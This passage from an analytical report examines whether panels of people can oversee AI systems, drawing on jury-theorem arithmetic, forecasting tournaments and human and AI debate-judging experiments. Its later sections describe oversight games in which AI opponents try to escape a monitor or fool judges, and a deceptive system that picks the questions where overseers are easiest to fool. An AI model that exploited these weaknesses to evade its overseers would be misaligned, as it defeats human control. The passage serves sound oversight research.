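Feedback can also be slow or missing, so people don't learn from their mistakes or find out whose judgment to trust. A problem can also be novel, so past cases are a poor guide. Slow feedback and novelty often go together, but a problem can have one without the other. For example, a bank may wait thirty years to see whether a borrower repays, but it still has millions of old loans to study.

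### Many interdependent parts

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) varied the complexity of a task while keeping its other features the same. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and participants aimed for the highest total value without breaking rules about who could live with or next to whom. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules. A complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules, so that moving one student could break several rules and force further moves. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program needed to find the best solution.

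All 1,200 participants first worked alone, which gave the researchers a record of each person's skill. The researchers then randomly assigned 828 of them to work either alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat, with ten minutes for each task. They compared the groups with sets of three people who had worked alone, picking one person from each set either at random or for having earlier scored highest, finished fastest or been most efficient. Comparing a group with the best of three people is a demanding test, because a group can beat its average member simply by containing one good person.

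Efficiency here means the score, as a percentage of the best possible score, divided by the minutes taken. Groups were less efficient than the selected individuals on the simplest version, but more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the most complex one. Working together added a roughly fixed delay, because groups kept exploring after finding their best solution and then took time to agree on submitting one. The benefit of reaching a good solution sooner grew with complexity until it outweighed this delay.

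The gains from working together grew as the problem became more complex, but they were gains in speed, so they support the second premise less strongly than they appear to. Over all levels of complexity, groups found better solutions than a randomly chosen individual and slightly worse ones than the individual with the highest earlier score. Efficiency, measured in points per minute, mostly reflects time, because average scores fell only from about 95 to 85 percent between the simplest and most complex versions, while the time taken tripled from two minutes to six. For example, a group that scores 85 in five minutes is more efficient, at 17 points a minute, than a person who scores 88 in six minutes, at 14.7, although the person's solution is better. The measure also uses elapsed time, so three people working for five minutes count as five minutes, not fifteen.

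Groups tried more solutions than individuals did, and more varied ones, but the best solution they found was no better than that of the highest-scoring individual. About 14 percent of the time, groups submitted a solution worse than the best one they had found, compared with about 6 percent for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest giving one member the power to end the discussion, and saving the best solution so far. Both ideas are easy to adopt, though the experiment did not test them.

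Whom the members copy may also matter. *Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017) describes a simulation of 100 agents searching for good combinations of 15 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice was independent of the others in the simplest setting and depended on all 14 others in the most complex. Copying the most successful contact worked well on simple problems, but following the majority of one's contacts worked better on complex ones. This is probably because agents who copy their most successful contact soon settle on the same decent solution, and nobody looks for a better one that is very different.

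Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020) found less favourable results for teamwork in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*. They asked 195 people to classify pictures from automatic cameras in a national park in Mozambique. Some participants practised on eight similar-looking kinds of antelope, and others on a broader mix of animals. Everyone then classified antelope pictures, alone or in pairs, without learning whether their answers were right.

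Pairs were slower than people working alone, whatever their training. Identifying the species was the hardest part of the task. By the end, people with antelope practice had improved their accuracy on it by 40 percent when they worked alone, but by only 24 percent when they worked with a partner who had the same practice. Pairing helped only when a person without antelope practice worked with someone who had it. On the other parts of the task, such as counting the animals, pairs and individuals were about equally accurate.

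The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In Straub and colleagues' experiment, a complex task is one that needs specialised knowledge, such as telling a kudu from a nyala, and each photograph can be classified independently. Two people can split the photographs and work without talking, so coordinating takes effort and adds little. Straub and colleagues also compared a pair's output with the combined output of two people working separately, which is a tougher standard than counting each minute a group works once, rather than once per member.

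So groups do better, at least on speed, when the parts of a problem depend on each other, while trained people working alone do better on work that divides neatly. A company whose AI agents make 1,000 changes a week could train reviewers to check most changes separately and discuss as a group only those that interact. However, both experiments used members of the public who worked together only briefly, and a problem with 18 students and 18 rules is tiny compared with the safety case for a new AI model.

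### When most people get it wrong

The effect of a low rate of correct answers is easier to calculate. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved what is now known as the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a probability p of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

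Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Together that makes about 65 percent. Larger groups do better still, but if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the same arithmetic works against them:

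| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem assumes that voters are independent, which a secret ballot does not ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other still share evidence, concepts and training, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. One response is to treat the shared evidence as fixed and ask how often people are right given that evidence. Their remaining errors may then be independent, but p falls below one half when the evidence is misleading. Whether a very large group is right then depends only on whether the evidence points most of its members towards the truth.

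Committees usually can't tell in advance which questions will mislead them. In a model published in 2018, Mirta Galesic, Daniel Barkoczi and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos worked out what this implies for group size. If a share e of the questions is easy, a group's average accuracy is e times its accuracy on easy questions plus (1 − e) times its accuracy on hard ones. Galesic estimated individual accuracy from past studies. Economic forecasters were right 86 percent of the time on easy questions and 43 percent on hard ones. The figures were 88 and 34 percent for elections, and 81 and 41 percent for medical diagnosis.

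Suppose 60 percent of a committee's questions are easy and its members are as accurate as the economic forecasters. On average, one person is then right 69 percent of the time, a majority of five or eleven about 73 percent, and a majority of 101 only 63 percent. The group of 101 gains almost nothing on easy questions, where five people already do very well, and loses heavily on hard ones. Galesic concludes that teams of five to nine can do as well as larger ones, or better, when surprising mistakes are possible.

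This result applies to majority votes, and Galesic notes that it does not apply to averages of numerical estimates. Asking for probabilities also preserves information that a vote discards. If six of eleven officials put the chance of serious harm at 45 percent and five put it at 80 percent, a majority thinks harm is less likely than not, but the average estimate is 61 percent. Averaging probabilities does not help when most people are confidently wrong, because it does not remove a shared bias.

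People also become less independent when a problem is hard, because they look to others for guidance. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) had 699 people choose repeatedly among three virtual slot machines with unpredictable payouts. Those in groups of two to 27 could see how many others had chosen each machine. The researchers made the task harder by bringing the machines' average payouts closer together.

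When one machine had twice as many followers as another, a typical person who copied was estimated to be about three times as likely to choose it as the other in the easiest version, about eight times in the middle version and about six times in the hardest. People also relied more on others' choices in larger groups. But most gave more weight to their own experience, and some avoided the crowd or chose almost at random, which limited the herding. Before conditions changed, groups clearly outperformed lone players only in the middle version. Lone players needed little help in the easiest version, and groups had little reliable knowledge to share in the hardest.

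The jury theorem's pessimistic prediction does not apply when a member can prove that an answer is correct. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin's team asked people to work out a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each turn, participants proposed an equation in letters, learned the result in letters, and then tested a guess about the code. Groups of three, four and five solved the problems in fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), Wiley and Jensen also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on similar problems.

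Psychologists call a problem intellective if one person can demonstrate its solution to the others. Suppose each of three people has a 40 percent chance of finding the answer. If they vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 35 percent of the time. If anyone who finds the answer can convince the rest, the group fails only when all three fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Laughlin's groups did even better than this reasoning predicts. They beat the best of the same number of people working alone, presumably because members built on one another's ideas. Three people were enough to produce this gain, and groups of four and five did no better.

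A low rate of correct answers does the most damage when nobody can show who is right. A regulator can sometimes avoid this by asking a question that a demonstration can answer. For example, instead of asking whether safeguards are strong, a committee can ask an engineer to try to break them. If the engineer succeeds, the committee knows the safeguards are not strong enough, though a failed attempt doesn't show that nobody else could break them.

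### When answers come late or never

Forecasts are less accurate when the outcome is further away, even by a few months. In the second year of the Good Judgment Project, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week of a question and 0.26 in its last week, on the older Brier scale, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.25 and 0.07. Their lead was about 0.2 in both weeks, but this made their error only 46 percent lower than the untrained forecasters' in the first week, compared with 73 percent lower in the last.

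For horizons of several years, the most informative test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI went through four stages of deliberation. They were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. This design was a serious attempt to apply the lessons of the earlier tournament.

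By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a middling participant and one in the top sixth. The benefit of pooling judgments thus persisted over about three years. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

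Individual forecasters nevertheless did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. One reason is that many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. Still, a regulator with a small budget should want to know what a trend line predicts before paying for a panel of forecasters.

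Slow feedback also takes away the most effective people-only method, choosing forecasters by their record. For a question about the year 2100, that method works only if forecasters who are accurate on short-run questions are also accurate on long-run ones. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100, so their records gave little help in deciding whose long-run view to trust.

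The remaining disagreement can be very large. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. The ordinary average of these figures is about 10 percent, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5 percent. A government might respond very differently to a 10 percent risk than to a 1.5 percent risk, and it has no scored outcomes to use in judging which averaging method works better.

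### How well groups have forecast AI

For this strategy, the most relevant novel subject is AI itself. Overseers need to know roughly what the next models will be able to do so that they can prepare tests, rules and staff. The participants in the 2022 tournament gave the following probabilities to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
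| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each of the four results is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The comparison is harsh, because it includes only events that happened and the four results share a cause. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so a forecaster who missed that was likely to miss all four.

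The error was still important, and superforecasters, who had the best general records, made the larger one. Their scepticism about change may have hurt them here. It had served them well on political questions, where change is rare and most people expect too much of it, but in AI rapid change was the trend. Scepticism cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped with AI, as Arb's researchers had suspected it might, although it did not make experts more accurate overall.

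The institute now runs a standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance above 81 percent and another quarter putting it below 30 percent.

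Two of the panel's shorter-range forecasts soon looked too low, as the 2022 forecasts had been. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best AI score on a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than expected. That score meant solving only five of 15 problems, so a little luck could have changed it considerably.

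In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80 percent reliability. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

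The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. It is too early to check these forecasts. The definition is also much stricter than many uses of the term, so the dates do not directly contradict AI company leaders who expect human-level AI before 2030.

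Defenders of forecasting can fairly reply that test scores don't measure effects in the world. An AI model can do very well on a benchmark and still be awkward to use in a hospital or a ministry, and most of the panel's forecasts about adoption have yet to resolve. Forecasters also learn. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in 2025 and again nine months later. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. In 2022 superforecasters were more doubtful about AI than the experts were, but by 2026 they expected general AI slightly earlier. A consistent error is also easier to correct than a random one, since a regulator that knows its advisers have underestimated the pace of AI can plan for faster progress than they predict.

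That correction will fail if progress changes pace, and groups can be slow to notice such a change. In the slot-machine experiment, one of the poor machines became the best after 40 rounds, without warning. In the easiest version, larger groups adapted better than smaller ones. In the middle version, where conformity was strongest, larger groups were more likely to stay with the old favourite, and for a few rounds groups overall did worse than people playing alone. In the hardest version, group size made little visible difference. A panel that sees its own median every month could get stuck in a similar way, so it seems wise to collect each member's forecast before anyone sees the median.

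### Where oversight decisions fall

Most decisions about AI combine several kinds of difficulty. Where a particular decision belongs is a matter of judgment, but four typical ones look roughly like this:

| Decision | Interdependent parts | Chance that most people are wrong | Feedback | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this code change contain a security hole? | Few to many | High if the hole is subtle | Immediate if someone can exploit it | Often low |
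| Which conditions should a release carry? | Many | Moderate | Months | Moderate |
| What will next year's models be able to do? | Few | High so far, with forecasts too low | Months | High |
| Will this release lead to serious harm? | Many | Unknown | Years, or never | High |

The regulator should look for one person who can find and demonstrate the security hole, and should not let a majority vote that the code is safe overrule that person. Two or three reviewers may be enough. If they find nothing, the committee must again rely on a judgment that nobody can demonstrate to be correct, and Condorcet's jury theorem applies again.

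A small group is well suited to setting release conditions if it can divide the work and one member has the authority to end the discussion. Forecasts of next year's models are better made by a panel whose forecasts are scored, and which starts from the trend, includes people who know the field and corrects for its past errors. In both cases the regulator can find out within a year or so whether its methods are working.

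The question about serious harm combines almost every difficulty, and a release decision depends on it. One response is to look for smaller questions that resolve sooner. The 22 participants in the follow-up study looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about AI risk. A regulator could do the same for a single model, for example by forecasting how many serious misuse attempts its monitors will catch in the first three months. It is uncertain how much such answers reveal about the larger danger. The 2022 tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and its organisers cannot check until then whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

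## Whether panels of people can check AI systems that know more than they do

Asking an engineer to break a model's safeguards works only if the engineer is skilled enough to find the flaws. If an AI system writes better code than anyone on the staff, it may leave flaws that none of them can find, or solve a problem in such an unfamiliar way that they cannot tell a flaw from a clever idea. The third premise is that better group judgment still helps people in this position. Whether it does depends on how much easier it is to check work than to produce it, and on whether people can use one AI system to check another without fully trusting either.

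### When checking is easier than producing

Solving a sudoku involves searching through a huge number of possible grids, while checking a solution involves looking at only one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives this difference in search as the general reason evaluating is usually easier than generating, but adds that in open-ended work the check is only approximate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from the factual gap between recalling and recognising. A person who cannot recall the name of a former prime minister may still pick it out of a list.

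Mathematical proof is the clearest case of easy checking. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step, so mathematicians don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this lets people who have never met build on one another's work. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the computer cannot.

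*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports two clusters of tasks in tests of language models as checkers. In one, which includes Sudoku, an answer is easier to check than to find. In the other, which includes multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. A regulator without a virologist would probably have the same trouble checking a claim about virology.

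Sometimes there is a quick way to check an answer, but it isn't obvious. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point to Freivalds' check, a random test for matrix products. To test whether A times B equals C, a checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a million multiplications, while five tests take about 150,000 steps. Finding a test like this can make a hard check easy, so an institution could pay people to look for more.

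Checking work can be harder for people than producing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research with AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. The problem gets worse as tasks become more complex, and tired reviewers start to skim. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that judging a given answer is easier than listing in advance everything that would count as acceptable. A regulator's staff might recognise a dangerous output when they see it, yet leave it off the list of outputs that an automated test should flag.

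Zhang and colleagues also work out when a person with little time can rely on spot checks. In one example, an organiser checks an AI-written conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks 20 of 100 requirements, 13 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding a conflict. If it breaks only one, the organiser needs 95 checks for the same chance.

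People also make mistakes while checking. If the organiser wrongly sees a problem in 2 percent of sound entries and rejects the schedule at the first failed check, a perfect schedule passes 13 checks 77 percent of the time and 95 checks only 15 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that each further check stops more false claims but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. Their simulations used an AI system instead of a human checker, so they do not show how reliable people would be.

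Spot checks thus do badly against a single well-hidden flaw. A reviewer would do much better if someone pointed out where to look.

### How debate works

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. For example, one system might argue that an AI-written program contains a hidden flaw, and the other that it doesn't. Each makes its case in the first round and can answer its opponent in later ones. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, then reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge does not have to search 10,000 lines of code, because the first debater has a reason to name the faulty line and the second to explain why it is harmless.

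The debate method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie when both sides are equally capable. If so, developers could use the judge's verdicts to train AI systems to be honest. One worry is that a debater may make an argument that sounds persuasive but is too hard for the judge to evaluate. Another is that judges have predictable biases, which a system could learn to exploit if its training rewards it for winning.

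Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In many experiments they assign the system the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 50 percent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judges could not see. Without such hidden information, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question themselves. Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts rather than from judges reasoning better about facts they already had.

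### People as judges of a debate

Carro and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to this strategy, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2026. They analysed how 507 people recruited online judged claims about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Neither had a text hidden from the judges, but the model presumably knew far more about the subjects than the judges did.

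The researchers wanted to know whether debate could correct people who started out wrong, so they chose a sample in which about half the participants held a true general belief about their subject and half held a false one. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read the debate and chose again. For example, someone who thought that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft had to decide whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, which was true, or had only paid for exploratory research and then given up, which was false.

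| Arrangement | Judged by | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | The same 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a group chat | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the chat |
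| Debate, then a chat with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% after the debate, 57.1% after the chat |

Among the 92 single judges, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. That improvement is too large to attribute to chance. Their final accuracy is harder to distinguish from guessing, because 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time. The judges started below 50 percent because many held a false belief that made the wrong statement look plausible. Accuracy among those judges rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most of them were still wrong after the debate.

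Judges who heard from a single adviser did not become more accurate. Their accuracy started ten points above that of the debate's judges and ended nine points below it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while that of the debate's judges, whose accuracy improved, rose only from 58 to 68. A regulator that hears only from the company's own AI system could therefore become more confident without being better informed.

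After reading a debate, judges who were more confident were still more likely to be right. In a pool of these judges, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Only 28 percent were that confident. An agency could accept the confident judges' verdicts and send the other cases to a specialist, though a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

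In another condition, participants read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58 percent of the time, close to the result for participants asked about the debated claim itself. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the correction spreads to related beliefs. The evidence is thin because the plausible range for that figure, 49 to 67 percent, includes the score expected from guessing.

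### What a panel adds

The weighted panels had the best result, 65.3 percent, which is clearly better than a coin toss. But they gained 19.4 points, only about three more than the single judge's 16.3, and they started at 45.8 percent while the single judge started at 41.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the debate. Comparing the same people is slightly more favorable to panels, since the 216 judges who made up the panels gained about 13 points individually.

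The three judges on each panel also never met, because the researchers grouped them afterwards from people who had read the same debate. When votes are weighted by confidence, a judge with a confidence of 95 outvotes two with confidences of 45 and 40. Weighted voting got 47 of the 72 panels right and a plain majority got 45, so the evidence for weighting is a difference of two panels. The majority result is about what the jury theorem would predict for three independent judges as accurate as these.

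Group discussion did not make the judges more accurate. In the group chats, two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes under a neutral coordinator. Seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Teams in the Good Judgment Project did benefit from working together, but they had months and could share articles that others had not seen. The debate judges had all read the same 600 words or so, so they had little new information to share.

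Carro and colleagues studied conformity more closely using panels of AI judges. They instructed some judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 54 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

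A correct minority was no safer than a mistaken one. In the panels of identical models, minority judges from the well-informed side dropped a right answer more often than minority judges from the misinformed side dropped a wrong one. Panels that mixed models from different companies, and gave each judge a different demographic description, showed the opposite pattern:

| Panel of AI judges | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
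|---|---|---|
| Three, identical | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, identical | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference in the identical panels could be chance, but the reversal in the diverse panels of seven is statistically clear. Discussion also raised the accuracy of those diverse panels from 58 to 64 percent. The experiment cannot separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the descriptions. It is also weak evidence about people, who did not conform in this way in the short chats. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic of averaging, in which a group gains little from members who make the same mistakes.

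Debate often failed to help AI judges working alone. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent (possibly by chance), and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This is a reason to keep people as judges, at least on subjects they know little about. But AI judges without an induced belief were right about 80 percent of the time before they read anything, well above the accuracy of the best human panels after a debate.

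The questions were also simpler than those in real oversight. Each had two short answers, and people found them hard because the subject was unfamiliar, not because the reasoning was long. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them. The debaters argued for whichever answer they were assigned, whereas a deceptive system could choose the questions on which its overseers are easiest to fool.

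### When people know what the AI system thinks

Unlike a judge in a debate, overseers in practice will often know which answer the AI system itself would give, and they will also know that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in that position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, in this case that the AI system is probably right.

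In one study, 192 people answered questions on medicine, two areas of law, and the invented language Lojban. They could question an OpenAI model that had already answered the same questions. People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after the conversation, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying the model's original answers.

Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers before the conversation. Reading them made no clear difference to participants' overall accuracy. It did make them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

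The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, again right three times out of four, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. That half scored 73 percent, and the other half scored 74. In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

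Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have succeeded just by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which works only while people know things that the model does not.

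A panel will find it hard to score better than it would by copying the AI system's answers, and this gets harder as the system improves. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A panel corrects four of its five mistakes, but also wrongly overrules ten of the 95 correct answers. The panel scores 89, six points worse than if it had copied the system. To beat the system's score, the panel would have to be right more than half the time when it overrules the system.

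Oversight should also be judged by how much harm each error does. If the five mistakes are security holes and the ten wrong objections each delay work by a day, the panel has done a good job. Copying the system would have let all five through, and a regulator who suspects that a system is deceptive cannot use copying as a safeguard. By this standard, the better accuracy on the model's wrong answers is the most encouraging result in Recchia and colleagues' work, but it still needs a test designed to measure it, with a more capable model.

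### What a critic has to add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. All the judges were AI systems. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution with no critic. No model had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong, so this baseline is stronger than one in which an adviser has to defend a falsehood half the time.

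Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's combined score for recognising correct and incorrect solutions rose by 7 to 16 points, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage was not enough for debate to help. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge had to check what the critic said.

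In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked less when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for one pair of OpenAI models, judges had checked the solution themselves in 67 to 82 percent without a critic and in only 16 to 31 percent with one. They summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Human committees may treat a consultant's report the same way, although this experiment cannot show it. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and they suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate.

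Later rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing, so one independent critique gave nearly the full benefit. Stopping after one critique could make review much cheaper. Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 changes a week that people should check, and three people each spend ten minutes reading a debate about each change. That takes 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time reviewers. If a single critique halves the reading time, six or seven reviewers can do the work.

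*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production. It also reports no research on how people could oversee large volumes of AI-written code and experiments.

### How much a better overseer gains

The benefit of better judgment also depends on how far the overseer is behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. They had AI overseers play against AI opponents that tried to defeat oversight. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

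1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. In each game, each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general rating from a public website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They assumed that a player's skill at a game stays flat until general ability reaches a minimum, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the player has mastered the game.

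The four games were a debate, a game of Mafia in which five players try to identify a hidden opponent, a hunt for hidden functions in computer code, and a simulated company whose monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping. In the debate and the simulated company, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did little or no better. In Mafia, both sides improved as they became more capable, but overseers improved faster. In the code game, added capability helped opponents more than overseers. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which added capability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

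They also calculated how well layered oversight would work. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then oversees the next, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Four steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time all succeed only 66 percent of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, and a gap of 400 points in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chances of success were:

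| Game | Layered oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden functions in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates. The success rates in the other games are far lower, but random play would almost never win them, so 10 percent there reflects some skill. Even so, no regulator would accept a safeguard with a 90 percent failure rate.

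The same formula can illustrate how much better judgment might help, though this calculation is not a result from the experiments and uses ratings within one game, not general ratings. An overseer 400 points behind has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent. If better methods add 100 points, the expected score rises to about 15 percent. For an overseer who starts level with the opponent, the same 100 points raise the score from 50 to 64 percent. Better methods therefore raise the expected score most when the overseer is not yet far behind.

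Nobody has measured how many points a panel of people would gain, but Carro and colleagues' results allow a rough guess if a right verdict counts as a win against the same debaters. Going from one judge at 57.6 percent accuracy to a weighted panel at 65.3 percent would then be worth about 55 points. Reading the debate, compared with judging without it, would be worth about 115. Both figures have wide margins of error and come from short questions with two possible answers.

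Engels and colleagues note that their games are simpler than real oversight and that their opponents misbehaved only because they were prompted to. No people took part, so the model cannot show how quickly human overseers would fall behind. But its formula implies that only the difference in ratings matters, so if the overseer and the opponent both gain 100 points, the expected score stays at 9 percent.

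## Whether AI will outpace the gains

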